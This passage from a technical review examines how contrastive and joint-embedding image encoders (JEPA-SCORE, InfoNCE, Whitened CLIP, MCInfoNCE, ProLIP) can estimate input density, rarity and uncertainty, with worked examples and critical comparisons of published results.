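*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only views of the same item do. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks trained to predict the embedding of one view from that of another. Papers use the term differently. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) calls these methods non-contrastive because nothing in their loss explicitly pushes unrelated samples apart, whereas *Gaussian Embeddings* also counts SimCLR and CLIP as JEPAs.

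In their model of the data, each training image is an original μ with a random alteration T. If the encoder ignores the alterations, all views of μ contribute to the same embedding, and a uniform output requires

$$p(\mu)\;\mathbb{E}_T\!\left[\frac{1}{\prod_k \sigma_k(\mu,T)}\right] = \text{constant}$$

Rearranging gives the theorem that, at the optimum of training, the density of an original is proportional to one over this average. The argument needs different originals to have different embeddings. Otherwise, as stated in a lemma leading up to the theorem, the encoder can stretch some of the inputs at an embedding more than others.

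The practical score uses a single view in place of the average:

$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k(x)$$

This shortcut can change the result. Suppose a photograph has two equally likely views, with volume factors of 2 and 8. The theorem combines these into 3.2, whose logarithm is 1.16, but a single view gives a logarithm of either 0.69 or 2.08.

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the score on artificial data from a mixture of Gaussians, whose true density is known. The table gives the correlation between the score and the true log density.

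| Training samples | 64 input dimensions | 128 input dimensions | 256 input dimensions | 512 input dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

More data helped, except in 256 dimensions. In two dimensions, the score was good enough to generate samples that followed the original distribution.

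They then applied it to pretrained image models: two versions of I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MetaCLIP. Only MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, was trained contrastively. I-JEPA and DINOv2 avoid collapse by having one network match the output of a teacher network. The results are therefore weak evidence about InfoNCE in particular.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so these tests are qualitative. Within an ImageNet class, the models tended to rank the same photographs as most and least likely. In bird classes, flying birds scored high and seated birds low. Images of galaxies, which were not in the training data, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs.

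The method takes only a few lines of code but a lot of computation. With 768 outputs and 150,528 inputs, the Jacobian for one photograph has about 116 million entries, which take up 460 megabytes at standard precision, and the program must then compute its singular values. Balestriero and colleagues call the method efficient but give no running times.

For a SimCLR-type encoder, the Jacobian used in the score has to include both the extra network and the normalisation, because InfoNCE spreads out the normalised outputs of that network. Dividing by the length ‖z‖ shrinks every singular value by the same factor, so in 128 dimensions, all else equal, a vector that is 10% longer has a score about 12 lower. Leaving out the normalisation could therefore change the ranking completely.

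### Does a high score mean a common input?

Flying birds might score high because their pictures are simple, not because they are common. They usually have plain sky behind them, while perched birds often have leaves and branches. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found evidence for this explanation in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by I-JEPA's Jacobian score and by how small their JPEG files were. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.58, with simpler images scoring higher. DINOv2 didn't follow this pattern on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the tiny images had to be greatly enlarged for its input. On ImageNet, DINOv2, I-JEPA and a diffusion model all followed it, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.66.

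Higher density estimates for simple images can be correct, because density is probability per unit of volume and simple images fill less of the space of possible pixel values. Suppose a dataset has equally many simple and complex images, each with 1,000 independent pixel values, and the values in the simple images vary half as much. A typical simple image then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the density of a typical complex one, although simple images are no more common.

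But Lu and colleagues found that the preference can depend little on the training data. They trained Glow, an image generator that computes densities with the change-of-variables formula, on a single, very complex image. It still ranked the CIFAR-10 test images much as a Glow trained on the full dataset did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89. They did not repeat this with I-JEPA or DINOv2, so it isn't known how far the finding applies to JEPA-SCORE. Galaxy images are mostly bright shapes on plain black, yet they score low, which suggests that JEPA-SCORE measures more than simplicity.

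Comparisons between datasets can also mislead, because the datasets may differ in ways unrelated to novelty, such as the camera used. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) demonstrates this with a different novelty score, based on the video model V-JEPA 2. When the driving clips came from several datasets, the score picked out the right ones with an average precision of 0.89. When all the clips came from one dataset, the same model's average precision fell to 0.29, close to chance, because it had mostly learned to tell the datasets apart.

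In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) ran a test that avoids this problem. Their encoder takes the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell as input and was trained with LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty instead of negatives. The data were immune cells, 1% to 10% of which had been exposed to a signalling protein, and the encoder received no labels identifying the exposed cells. For three pairings of protein and cell type with a well-established response, JEPA-SCORE picked out the exposed cells better than seven other methods whenever those cells made up more than 1% of the data.

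Karin and colleagues also tried to find the exposed cells from their positions in the same embedding. Measures based on nearest neighbours and distance from the centre did worse than chance, so these rare cells looked more typical than the common ones. This fits the idea that density is reflected in how much the encoder stretches the data, but a perfectly even spread would give results at chance level, not below it. The formula may explain the difference, since a rare group ends up more crowded than average if the encoder compresses it by more than its rarity calls for.

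Some compression of this kind seems likely, because the Gaussian penalty is averaged over all cells and so constrains a small group only weakly. Karin and colleagues also found that the embeddings of two rare groups depended mostly on one or two genes, so the score may be low partly because a few genes are enough to recognise the group. Across whole cell types in a heart dataset, however, the score did follow abundance, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Karin and colleagues caution that they can't yet separate true rarity from the model's uncertainty.

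They could compute the score for hundreds of thousands of cells because their encoder is a small network. For a transformer with over 100 million parameters, they estimate that computing the Jacobian would take about 2,000 times as much computation per cell.

### Steering an image generator towards rare images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, use JEPA-SCORE to steer this process towards unusual images. At some steps, their program estimates what the finished image will look like, computes its score with DINOv2, and changes the image slightly to lower the score.

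The full Jacobian would be too expensive to use repeatedly, so they take three shortcuts:

- A random projection compresses the Jacobian, and the program uses only about its ten largest singular values.
- When computing how the score changes with the image, the program treats the projection as fixed, which saves memory.
- Steering starts only after the first fifth or so of the process, because earlier estimates are too blurry for DINOv2, and then happens only every few steps.

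With so few singular values, the program no longer estimates log density. Park and Um argue that the smaller values differ little between images, so leaving them out hardly affects the ranking. In their tests, using 15 values instead of 9 brought no clear benefit.

On ImageNet, steering lowered the average JEPA-SCORE of the generated images from −102 to −242, while four earlier methods for generating rare images had averages between −72 and −126. Because steering is designed to lower this score, the result mainly confirms that it does so. A more independent test used the generated images as extra training data for a classifier of 40 facial attributes. Adding 30,000 steered images raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.746 to 0.775. The best earlier method reached 0.757 with 50,000 images, though the two methods had about the same accuracy.

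Which images score as rare depends on the encoder's training data. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest DINOv2 scores, 15 were birds and 6 were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the scores presumably reflect the much larger collection of web images that DINOv2 was trained on.

### The ratio that InfoNCE learns

InfoNCE does estimate something about probabilities, and no Jacobian is needed to read it. Of the M + 1 candidates for an anchor x, one comes from p(y|x), the distribution of partners for this anchor, and the others come from p(y), the distribution of candidates in general. If candidate i is the partner, the probability of drawing this set is

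$$p(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i} p(y_j) = \frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{p(y_i)}\prod_{j} p(y_j)$$

The product on the right is the same whichever candidate is the partner. The right probability for candidate i is therefore its ratio p(y_i|x)/p(y_i) divided by the sum of all the ratios. The softmax gives exactly this if

$$e^{s(x,y)/\tau} = c(x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

where c(x) can be any positive factor that depends only on the anchor, because it cancels. This is the density ratio that van den Oord and colleagues derived in 2018.

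Suppose the caption "a dog on a beach" belongs to one photograph in 10,000 overall, but to one in 20 of those that look like x. The ratio is 500. At τ = 0.1, the caption's similarity to x should be 0.62 higher than that of a caption unrelated to x, whose ratio is 1.

The ratio doesn't give p(x). Suppose people describe two photographs of the same dog in the same way, but one appears on the web a hundred times as often as the other. Then p(y|x) is the same for both, and so is every ratio. An ideal encoder could give both photographs the same embedding, which wouldn't show which one is more common.

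Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, remove the unknown factor by dividing by its estimated value,

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\, e^{s(x,y)/\tau}$$

This is the crowding g(u) from the uniformity term, measured with captions around a photograph. If the captions were spread perfectly evenly, it would be the same for every photograph.

The ratio is useful for tasks that only need to compare two densities. Uchiyama and colleagues used it to train a new CLIP model to recognise pets well. They gave each training photograph a weight based on its similarity to the prompt "A photo of pets", which estimates how much more common the photograph would be in a collection of pet pictures than in general. Partway through training, the weighting had raised accuracy on a pet dataset by 2 to 8 percentage points.

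The ratios also measure how much a caption narrows down the possible photographs. Captions that quoted unusual signs scored about 8.5. Annotators' notes such as "There is no image to provide a caption for." scored lowest, around 1.7. This measure differs from rarity, because such notes may be rare but don't describe a photograph.

### Scores based on position

Most methods for judging how typical an input is use the position of its embedding, because this takes far less computation than a Jacobian. They estimate the embedding density term in the change-of-variables formula and leave out the Jacobian term, so they work only to the extent that the embeddings are unevenly spread.

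An early example is the outlier detector of Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*. They trained an encoder with SimCLR's loss, grouped the features of the training images into clusters, and measured how far a new image's features z lay from each cluster by the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (z-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-m)$$

Here m is the cluster's mean and Σ its covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training images vary little. When Sehwag and colleagues tried to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, the directions with the most variance helped least, although they contribute the most to the ordinary distance. They used features from before the extra network, where InfoNCE doesn't directly enforce an even spread.

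Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, apply the same formula to CLIP with a single cluster for all photographs and another for all captions. They subtract the average embedding and whiten the result to a variance of 1 in every direction. The squared length of the whitened vector y is then D². Treating y as a draw from a standard Gaussian gives

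$$\log p = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d\log 2\pi + \lVert y\rVert^2\right)$$

so longer vectors are less likely. Once the program has the whitening matrix, each new image takes only one matrix multiplication.

The score responds sensibly to many changes. Adding noise to ImageNet photographs, or replacing them with drawings or video game scenes, made the whitened vectors longer. Captions received lower likelihoods when Betser and colleagues replaced "woman" with "bride" or added a name. The score also separated captions from general text almost perfectly.

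If the original embeddings had length one and covered the hypersphere evenly, their average would be zero and their variance would be 1/d in every direction, so whitening would only multiply each vector by √d. For d = 768, every photograph's whitened embedding would have length 27.7, and every photograph would have the same likelihood. The score therefore depends entirely on how unevenly CLIP spreads its embeddings. The unevenness is large. Betser and colleagues found that the similarities between different photographs centre on about 0.5, whereas an even spread would centre them on 0.

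Even the Gaussian model doesn't quite explain why the score works. In a standard Gaussian with 768 dimensions, lengths have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, but Betser and colleagues measured 3.94 for photographs. They give the theoretical value as 3.96, but they seem to have put the measured average length into a formula that requires the Gaussian average. So the differences in length that make the score informative are also mostly departures from the Gaussian.

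The score compares an image with a reference collection, so it depends on which collection is used. Betser and colleagues computed one whitening matrix from MS-COCO and another from Flickr8k, a similar collection. The two resulting sets of likelihoods had a correlation of 0.69 on MS-COCO images and 0.77 on Flickr8k images.

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) proposes a simpler score called conformity, which is an input's average similarity to all other inputs. This nearly equals the input's similarity to the average embedding. If the embeddings were evenly spread, conformity would be zero for every input. For photographs embedded with CLIP, Uchiyama and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.63 between conformity and the Whitened CLIP likelihood, so the two scores are related but not interchangeable.

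It is unclear how much these methods lose by leaving out the stretching term. In Glow, where both terms of the formula are exact, Lu and colleagues found that the ranking of CIFAR-10 images by density correlated at 0.998 with the stretching term and 0.59 with the position term. Glow learns to make its outputs Gaussian, so their positions should retain little information. CLIP's embeddings are much less evenly spread, so their positions may contain more information.

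### Where unfamiliar inputs land

A detector based on position works only if unfamiliar inputs are embedded away from the training data. InfoNCE gives no reason to expect this. The loss involves only training inputs and rewards spreading them over the whole sphere, so training doesn't leave an empty region for other inputs.

Suppose an encoder that maps inputs onto the circle is trained on values between 0 and 2, then receives an input of 5. The cumulative distribution F is 1 at that point, so the ideal encoder sends the input to 360 degrees, which is also the position of 0 and 2. The new embedding therefore has the usual number of neighbours. The slope of F at 5 is zero, so the encoder's stretching would correctly indicate a density of zero. But a real network has not been trained on inputs near 5, so its slope there depends on how its weights extrapolate.

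In high dimensions, a finite training set leaves gaps on the sphere. If 50,000 training embeddings are spread evenly in 128 dimensions, a random point on the sphere is typically about 69 degrees from the nearest one. A new photograph of a familiar kind may land much closer than that to a training image. Distance can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs that land in the gaps, which may be why the similarity score in CSI worked as well as it did. However, unfamiliar inputs need not land there. A photograph of an unknown animal with grey fur may land among the cats because the encoder responds to the fur. The length of its raw vector might still indicate that it is unfamiliar, but normalisation discards the length.

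The stretching may also be unreliable for such inputs, since the theorem behind JEPA-SCORE covers only the encoder's training data. Karin and colleagues leave open how to interpret the score of a cell outside that data.

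## Encoders trained to output a distribution

An ordinary encoder's vector lengths, positions and stretching can give some indication of how common or ambiguous an input is, but InfoNCE doesn't train them to do so. The alternative is to train an encoder to output a confidence estimate with each embedding.

The softmax inside InfoNCE only compares candidates, so its probabilities don't measure the encoder's confidence. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", CLIP at β = 100 gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. These similarities produce the same probability whether the photograph is sharp or blurred, and even if it shows a fox.

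### The fixed width behind InfoNCE

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, worked out what an ideal encoder's similarities mean. They suppose that a few hidden variables z, such as an object's position and lighting, determine each photograph x through an unknown function g. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The hidden variables are vectors of length one, spread evenly over a hypersphere.
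- The partner's hidden variables follow a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution around z, with the same concentration κ for every item.
- The function g never produces the same photograph from two different values of z.
- The encoder is smooth and flexible enough, and it minimises InfoNCE with unlimited negatives.

Under these assumptions the loss becomes, up to a constant, a cross-entropy between two distributions. One is the true distribution of partners around z. The other is the distribution that the encoder's similarities imply:

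$$q(\tilde z\mid z) \propto e^{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)/\tau}$$

A cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best encoder satisfies κ z·z̃ = f(x)·f(x̃)/τ for every pair. If κ = 1/τ, the angles between embeddings equal the angles between the hidden variables. A map that preserves the angle between every pair of points on a sphere can only rotate or reflect it, so the encoder has recovered the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection.

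The implied distribution is vMF with concentration 1/τ for every photograph x, so it is equally wide for a sharp photograph and a blurred one. That width describes how far apart positive pairs lie, not uncertainty about which z produced x. The third assumption rules out such uncertainty, because it lets only one value of z produce each photograph.

In this setting, even the ideal encoder gives partners different embeddings. On the ordinary sphere with κ = 10, their average similarity is 0.9. Since any two values of z can occur as partners, an encoder could raise this average to 1 only by collapsing, which means mapping every input to the same point.

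### How well the recovery result holds up

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten-dimensional hidden vectors and a random neural network as g. They measured R², the share of variation in the hidden variables that a linear function of the embeddings explains. R² was 99.4% when the assumptions held, and 99.9% both when partners had κ = 10 but the loss used κ = 1 and when partners followed a Laplace distribution. Recovery failed once the hidden variables as a whole were more concentrated than the partners around each anchor, because partners then looked no different from negatives.

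Real image alterations violate the second assumption in another way, because they change some hidden variables much more than others. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, gave five of ten hidden variables a different concentration from the rest. Ordinary InfoNCE then recovered almost nothing about the variables that changed more between partners. Their modified loss, AnInfoNCE, learns a separate concentration for each dimension and recovered both groups. On real photographs, AnInfoNCE made the features less useful for classification.

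| Data | Loss | Accuracy at naming the class | Average accuracy at detecting colour and brightness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

Rusak and colleagues traced the trade-off to the image alterations. With computer-generated scenes, they could create partners by changing the hidden variables directly. AnInfoNCE then matched InfoNCE's perfect class accuracy and recovered far more of the hidden variables (a nonlinear R² of 0.94 against 0.24). When they used ordinary crops and colour changes on the same scenes, AnInfoNCE's class accuracy fell to 84%. They also examined the hidden variables of altered handwritten digits and found that partners could form two separate clusters, which no vMF patch describes.

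A hidden variable that never changes between partners causes a different failure. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) trained encoders on the ordinary sphere with five choices of g. R² was at least 0.99 for every choice when all the hidden variables could change, but dropped to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five when one coordinate was held fixed within each pair.

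The reason is that partners have the same value on the fixed coordinate and differ only in the others. An encoder can shrink those others slightly before normalising. Alignment then improves in proportion to the shrinkage, while uniformity worsens only with the square of the shrinkage, so a small amount of shrinkage always lowers the loss. Encoders designed to invert the particular g still reached at least 0.88.

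This case matters in practice because ordinary alterations are supposed to leave the object in the picture unchanged. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reports a weaker result for it, proved by von Kügelgen and colleagues: contrastive learning can recover the unchanging part as a whole, up to an invertible function. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) describes the equivalent result for two modalities, such as pictures and text, in which the encoders isolate what the two share without separating it into individual factors.

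AnInfoNCE lets the concentration vary by dimension, but it remains the same for every input.

### Moving the average inside the logarithm

Kirchhof and colleagues dropped the assumption that each photograph comes from only one z. In their model, a blurred photograph x could have come from many values of z, which follow a vMF distribution with direction μ(x) and concentration κ(x). A separate constant, κ_pos, describes how far apart partners lie and plays the role of β.

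The encoder outputs an estimate of both μ and κ. Their loss, MCInfoNCE, draws embeddings from the patches of the anchor, the partner and the negatives, and averages the InfoNCE fraction over the draws before taking the logarithm. Apart from a constant, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}} = -\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{draws}}\left[\frac{e^{\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, u\cdot v}}{e^{\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, u\cdot v} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, u\cdot w_i}}\right]$$

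where u, v and w_i are the draws for the anchor, partner and negatives. The ordinary loss for a stochastic encoder takes the logarithm first and then averages, which is why the variance of the Apple encoder fell to zero.

An ambiguous photograph might have a cat as its partner half the time and a dog the other half. One encoder maps the photograph to a point between the cat and dog groups, which always gives the partner a probability of 0.3. Another encoder outputs a distribution whose samples land among the cats half the time and among the dogs the other half. A sample gives the partner a probability of 0.9 if it lands in the partner's group and 0.001 if it lands in the other.

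With the average outside the logarithm, the patch has a loss of 3.51, because draws in the wrong group have such high losses. The point between the groups has a loss of 1.20, so it does better under the ordinary loss. With the average inside, the patch gives the partner a probability of about 0.45 whichever animal it is, and its loss falls to 0.80, below the point's 1.20.

A program can't average over every possible draw, so it averages over a limited number. This table shows how the patch's expected loss depends on that number.

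| Draws averaged inside the logarithm | Expected loss of the patch | Loss of the point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.51 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 1.20 |

With a single draw, MCInfoNCE has nothing to average and becomes the ordinary InfoNCE loss with added noise. With only a few draws, it still overestimates the loss for a wide distribution, which pushes the encoder towards overconfidence. Kirchhof and colleagues used 512 draws for artificial data and 128 for photographs.

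### Why the best encoder has the right widths

The proof that MCInfoNCE recovers the true distributions has four steps.

1. With unlimited negatives and evenly spread embeddings, the denominator is the same for every anchor. The loss then depends on the probability that two inputs are partners, averaged over the encoder's patches for both. Up to a constant, it is a cross-entropy between the true values of this probability and the encoder's values, so it is lowest when the two agree for every pair of inputs.
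2. For vMF patches, the probability depends on three numbers only: the similarity of the two directions and the two concentrations.
3. Compare an input with itself. The similarity of the directions is then 1, and the probability rises steadily with κ. If the encoder's probability is right, its κ must be right too.
4. With the concentrations settled, the probability rises steadily with the similarity of the directions. All similarities must therefore be right, and the directions match the true ones up to a rotation or reflection.

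Step 1 doesn't depend on the shape of the patches, but the later steps do. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the proof would need to be extended to cover patches with several peaks, such as one on cats and another on dogs. The theorem also assumes that κ_pos is known, but in practice it has to be tuned, like the temperature.

### Good ranking, poor calibration

Kirchhof and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known concentrations, using ten dimensions and κ_pos = 20. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true concentrations, and the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of the error in κ.

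| True κ | Correlation for similarities between directions | Correlation for κ | Error in κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 (ambiguous) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 6.15 |
| 64 to 128 (clear) | 0.98 | 0.64 | 125 |
| Unlimited (no ambiguity) | 0.98 | – | Predicted κ grows without limit |

The last row connects MCInfoNCE with deterministic encoders. When the inputs determine z exactly, the patches shrink towards points even though the loss allows them to be wide.

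The encoder ranks inputs by ambiguity fairly well, but its κ values are poor. Predicting 24 for every ambiguous input could never be wrong by more than 8, so the encoder's error of 6.15 is a modest result. Predicting 96 for every clear input could never be wrong by more than 32, and the encoder's error was about four times that. These errors occurred even though the experiment supplied the true κ_pos and scaled the encoder's starting outputs to the true range of κ.

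Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the limited number of draws. That can't explain all of the error, because the error for ambiguous inputs was lower with 16 draws (4.55) than with 512.

κ is also harder to estimate for clear inputs because the data contain little information about high values of κ. If all inputs have the same κ and their directions are evenly spread, the average similarity between partners' directions in this experiment is 0.45 for κ = 16, 0.60 for κ = 32, 0.69 for κ = 64, 0.74 for κ = 128 and 0.80 for unlimited κ. Doubling a low κ therefore noticeably changes the pairs, but above 128 even a very large error in κ has little effect on the loss.

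The poor values of κ matter only for some uses. Setting aside the most doubtful tenth of a collection requires only the ranking. Kirchhof and colleagues also propose using κ to draw a region around a query that contains its true z with a chosen probability, such as 95%, which requires accurate values. On the ordinary sphere, if an encoder outputs twice the true κ, its 95% regions are too small and contain the true z only about 78% of the time.

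The method tolerated some wrong assumptions. When the true distributions were Gaussian or Laplace, the rank correlation for their spread was 0.70 and 0.66 respectively, compared with 0.75 for vMF. Encoders with 8 to 32 dimensions all ranked κ with a correlation above 0.6, even though the hidden space had 10. Most encoders in use have far more than 40 dimensions, and results got considerably worse when both spaces had 40 or more. Kirchhof and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generating good training pairs in their experiment.

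In the same experiment, an ordinary encoder trained with InfoNCE ranked the similarities between directions as well as MCInfoNCE did (0.99), but its typical error was 0.83 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.04 for MCInfoNCE. It placed the embeddings much too close together, probably because ambiguity scatters partners more widely than the fixed temperature allows for. The encoder can't widen its patches, but crowding all the embeddings together has the same effect as raising the temperature.

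### Concentration on photographs

Nobody knows the true κ of a photograph, so Kirchhof and colleagues compared the predicted values with two signs of ambiguity: how much of each image remained after cropping, and how much people had disagreed when classifying the CIFAR-10 test images. This training used labels, since two images counted as partners if they had the same class.

The encoder started from a network trained to classify CIFAR-10. The length of its output vector served as κ. This length sets the width of the patch and so affects the loss, whereas in SimCLR nothing trains it.

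Kirchhof and colleagues also adapted two rival losses:

- Hedged instance embeddings, from Oh and colleagues, judge each pair separately. The program averages the probability of a match over draws from the two patches.
- The expected likelihood kernel needs no draws. It measures how much two patches overlap and uses this in InfoNCE in place of the similarity between points.

The table gives results for all three, with rank correlations except in the third column.

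| Loss | Artificial data: true κ | Artificial data: error in κ | Photographs: crop size | Photographs: human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged instance embeddings | −0.02 | About 10¹⁴ | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 21.7 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 6.15 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The kernel ranked κ best on artificial data and worst on photographs. Hedged embeddings did the reverse, and their κ was worthless on artificial data. Recovering the true κ in a controlled test is therefore a poor guide to how well a method detects ambiguous photographs. The comparison left out the penalty on patch width that Oh and colleagues originally used, which might have improved hedged embeddings' results on artificial data.

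The correlation with crop size is also somewhat inflated, because Kirchhof and colleagues chose when to stop training using the same measure on separate validation images. The correlation with human disagreement is a more independent test, but it is only 0.29. This may be partly because people agree almost completely on most CIFAR-10 images, which leaves little disagreement to predict.

Some of the information could also come from the network's earlier training, since vector length tends to reflect ambiguity even when the loss doesn't use it. Earlier training isn't necessary, though, because in a single comparison an encoder trained from scratch reached 0.62 for crop size and 0.31 for human disagreement, against 0.70 and 0.33 with the earlier training. The table doesn't include vector lengths from an ordinary InfoNCE encoder, whose loss ignores length, so it doesn't show how much information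 MCInfoNCE adds to them.

The predicted κ helped in deciding which results to trust. As Kirchhof and colleagues removed more of the images with the lowest κ, the nearest neighbour of a remaining image belonged to the right class more often. Predicting κ also didn't make the directions worse. The nearest neighbour was right for 86.3% of images with MCInfoNCE and 85.8% with InfoNCE.

The method also doesn't need several people to label each image. With the standard CIFAR-10 labels, one per image, the correlations were 0.69 for crop size and 0.28 for human disagreement.

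### Holding the variance up with a penalty

Jeong and colleagues kept the ordinary order of logarithm and average and added a penalty on narrow distributions, a method they call variational contrastive learning. For each view, the encoder outputs a mean vector μ and a variance σ_i² for each of the d dimensions. The program draws a vector from this Gaussian, normalises it and computes InfoNCE. It then adds

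$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard Gaussian, divided by d. Normalising a standard Gaussian gives the uniform distribution on the sphere, so the penalty pulls each input's distribution towards uniform. The logarithmic term keeps the variance from collapsing, as in a variational autoencoder.

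The penalty spreads out the distribution for each input, while the uniformity term of InfoNCE spreads out the embeddings of the whole dataset. If the penalty reached its minimum, each input's distribution would be spread over the whole sphere, and an embedding would carry no information about its input.

The balance between the two forces is easy to work out for an ideal encoder with many dimensions and equal variance in each. Let V be the variance of the normalised draws around their average. Noise in both views adds βV to InfoNCE. The smallest penalty compatible with V is −½ log V, so the total extra cost is

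$$\beta V - \tfrac{1}{2}\log V$$

which is lowest at V = τ/2. At τ = 0.5 the remaining variance is 0.25, and at τ = 0.1 it is 0.05. Multiplying the penalty by a weight multiplies V by the same weight. Nothing about the individual input appears in the result, so the penalty and the temperature set the basic level of variance.

Ambiguity can change the best variance. If the directions of an input's two views have an average similarity of only a, reducing the noise helps less, and the best variance becomes τ/(2a), which is twice as large for a = 0.5 as for a = 1. In principle, inputs whose views disagree should therefore get wider patches.

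Jeong and colleagues tested the method on five image collections, using the mean vector as the embedding. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier. SupCon is a contrastive method that uses labels to choose partners.

| Data | SimCLR | SimCLR with penalty | SupCon | SupCon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% | 81.5% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 54.6% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
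| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.0% | 37.7% | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| STL-10 | 60.4% | 60.1% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 43.1% | 48.5% | 87.1% | 83.1% |

The method's nine-point loss on Tiny-ImageNet is inconsistent with the claim that it matches or exceeds deterministic encoders. Its largest gains are over a weak baseline. Rusak and colleagues got 90.9% on CIFAR-10 using ordinary InfoNCE and the same type of network, trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The penalty did make the embeddings use more dimensions, nearly twice as many on CIFAR-100.

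Jeong and colleagues also tried drawing up to 64 vectors per image. The extra draws only enlarge the batch and the average stays outside the logarithm, so the method is still different from MCInfoNCE. On STL-10, SimCLR with the penalty did slightly worse with more draws, falling from 60.1% with one to 56.9% with 64.

### Does the variance describe the input?

Typical, easily recognised images got the largest variances and unusual ones got the smallest, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of uncertainty. Variance also tended to fall as people disagreed more about an image's class.

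Jeong and colleagues suggest that a typical image has a wider range of suitable embeddings, and that its variance reflects this range rather than uncertainty. They plot the relationship between variance and human disagreement as a fitted line but give no correlation coefficient, and in an appendix they describe the relationship as both positive and negative within a few sentences.

Part of the confusion may arise because they report the variance of the Gaussian before normalisation, but the loss depends on the patch on the sphere after normalisation. The width of that patch depends on the ratio of σ to the length of μ. For a narrow patch, doubling the length of μ while keeping σ fixed roughly halves the width. In their encoder, cats and dogs had small variances and short mean vectors, so their patches could be narrower or wider than those of other classes.

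The variances also differ little between classes. For CIFAR-10 in 128 dimensions, the class averages correspond to a typical σ² from about 0.22 for cats to 0.25 for horses. An ideal encoder would have these values at temperatures of 0.45 to 0.5. This suggests that the penalty and temperature determine most of the variance, and the input adjusts it only slightly. A direct test would be to train encoders with different penalty weights and check whether they rank the same images as uncertain.

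### Image-text models

Image-text models also have to represent ambiguous captions, such as "a train". In *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced ProLIP, which outputs a Gaussian for every picture and caption. They trained it from scratch on about a billion image-caption pairs. To predict the variances, the model adds one token to each input, which requires almost no additional parameters.

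ProLIP doesn't use InfoNCE. It judges each picture and caption separately as a match or not, based on the score

$$s = \mu_v\cdot\mu_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_v + V_t\right)$$

Here μ_v and μ_t are the normalised mean vectors of the picture and the caption, and V_v and V_t are their total variances. A larger variance lowers the score, which increases the loss for true pairs but reduces it for all other pairs, so the variance doesn't have to shrink to zero. A general caption suits many photographs that training treats as mismatches, and a larger variance reduces the loss from those pairs.

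When ProLIP searches for a picture's caption, the captions' variances affect the ranking, but the picture's own variance does not, because it lowers the scores of all captions equally.

Chun and colleagues found that this loss alone often produced variances that made little sense to people, such as a small variance, in some cases, for a caption as general as "photo". They therefore added a second loss that pushes a caption's distribution to include that of its picture, and the distribution of an input with 75% of its tokens masked to include that of the full input. A further penalty keeps the variances from becoming too small.

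The trained model assigns more uncertainty to captions than to pictures, and more to shorter captions than to longer ones. When Chun and colleagues removed the background from a photograph, its uncertainty rose from 0.109 to 0.117. These results are reasonable, but they are weak evidence that the model learned ambiguity from the data, because the added loss directly trains it to produce the first result and something close to the other two.

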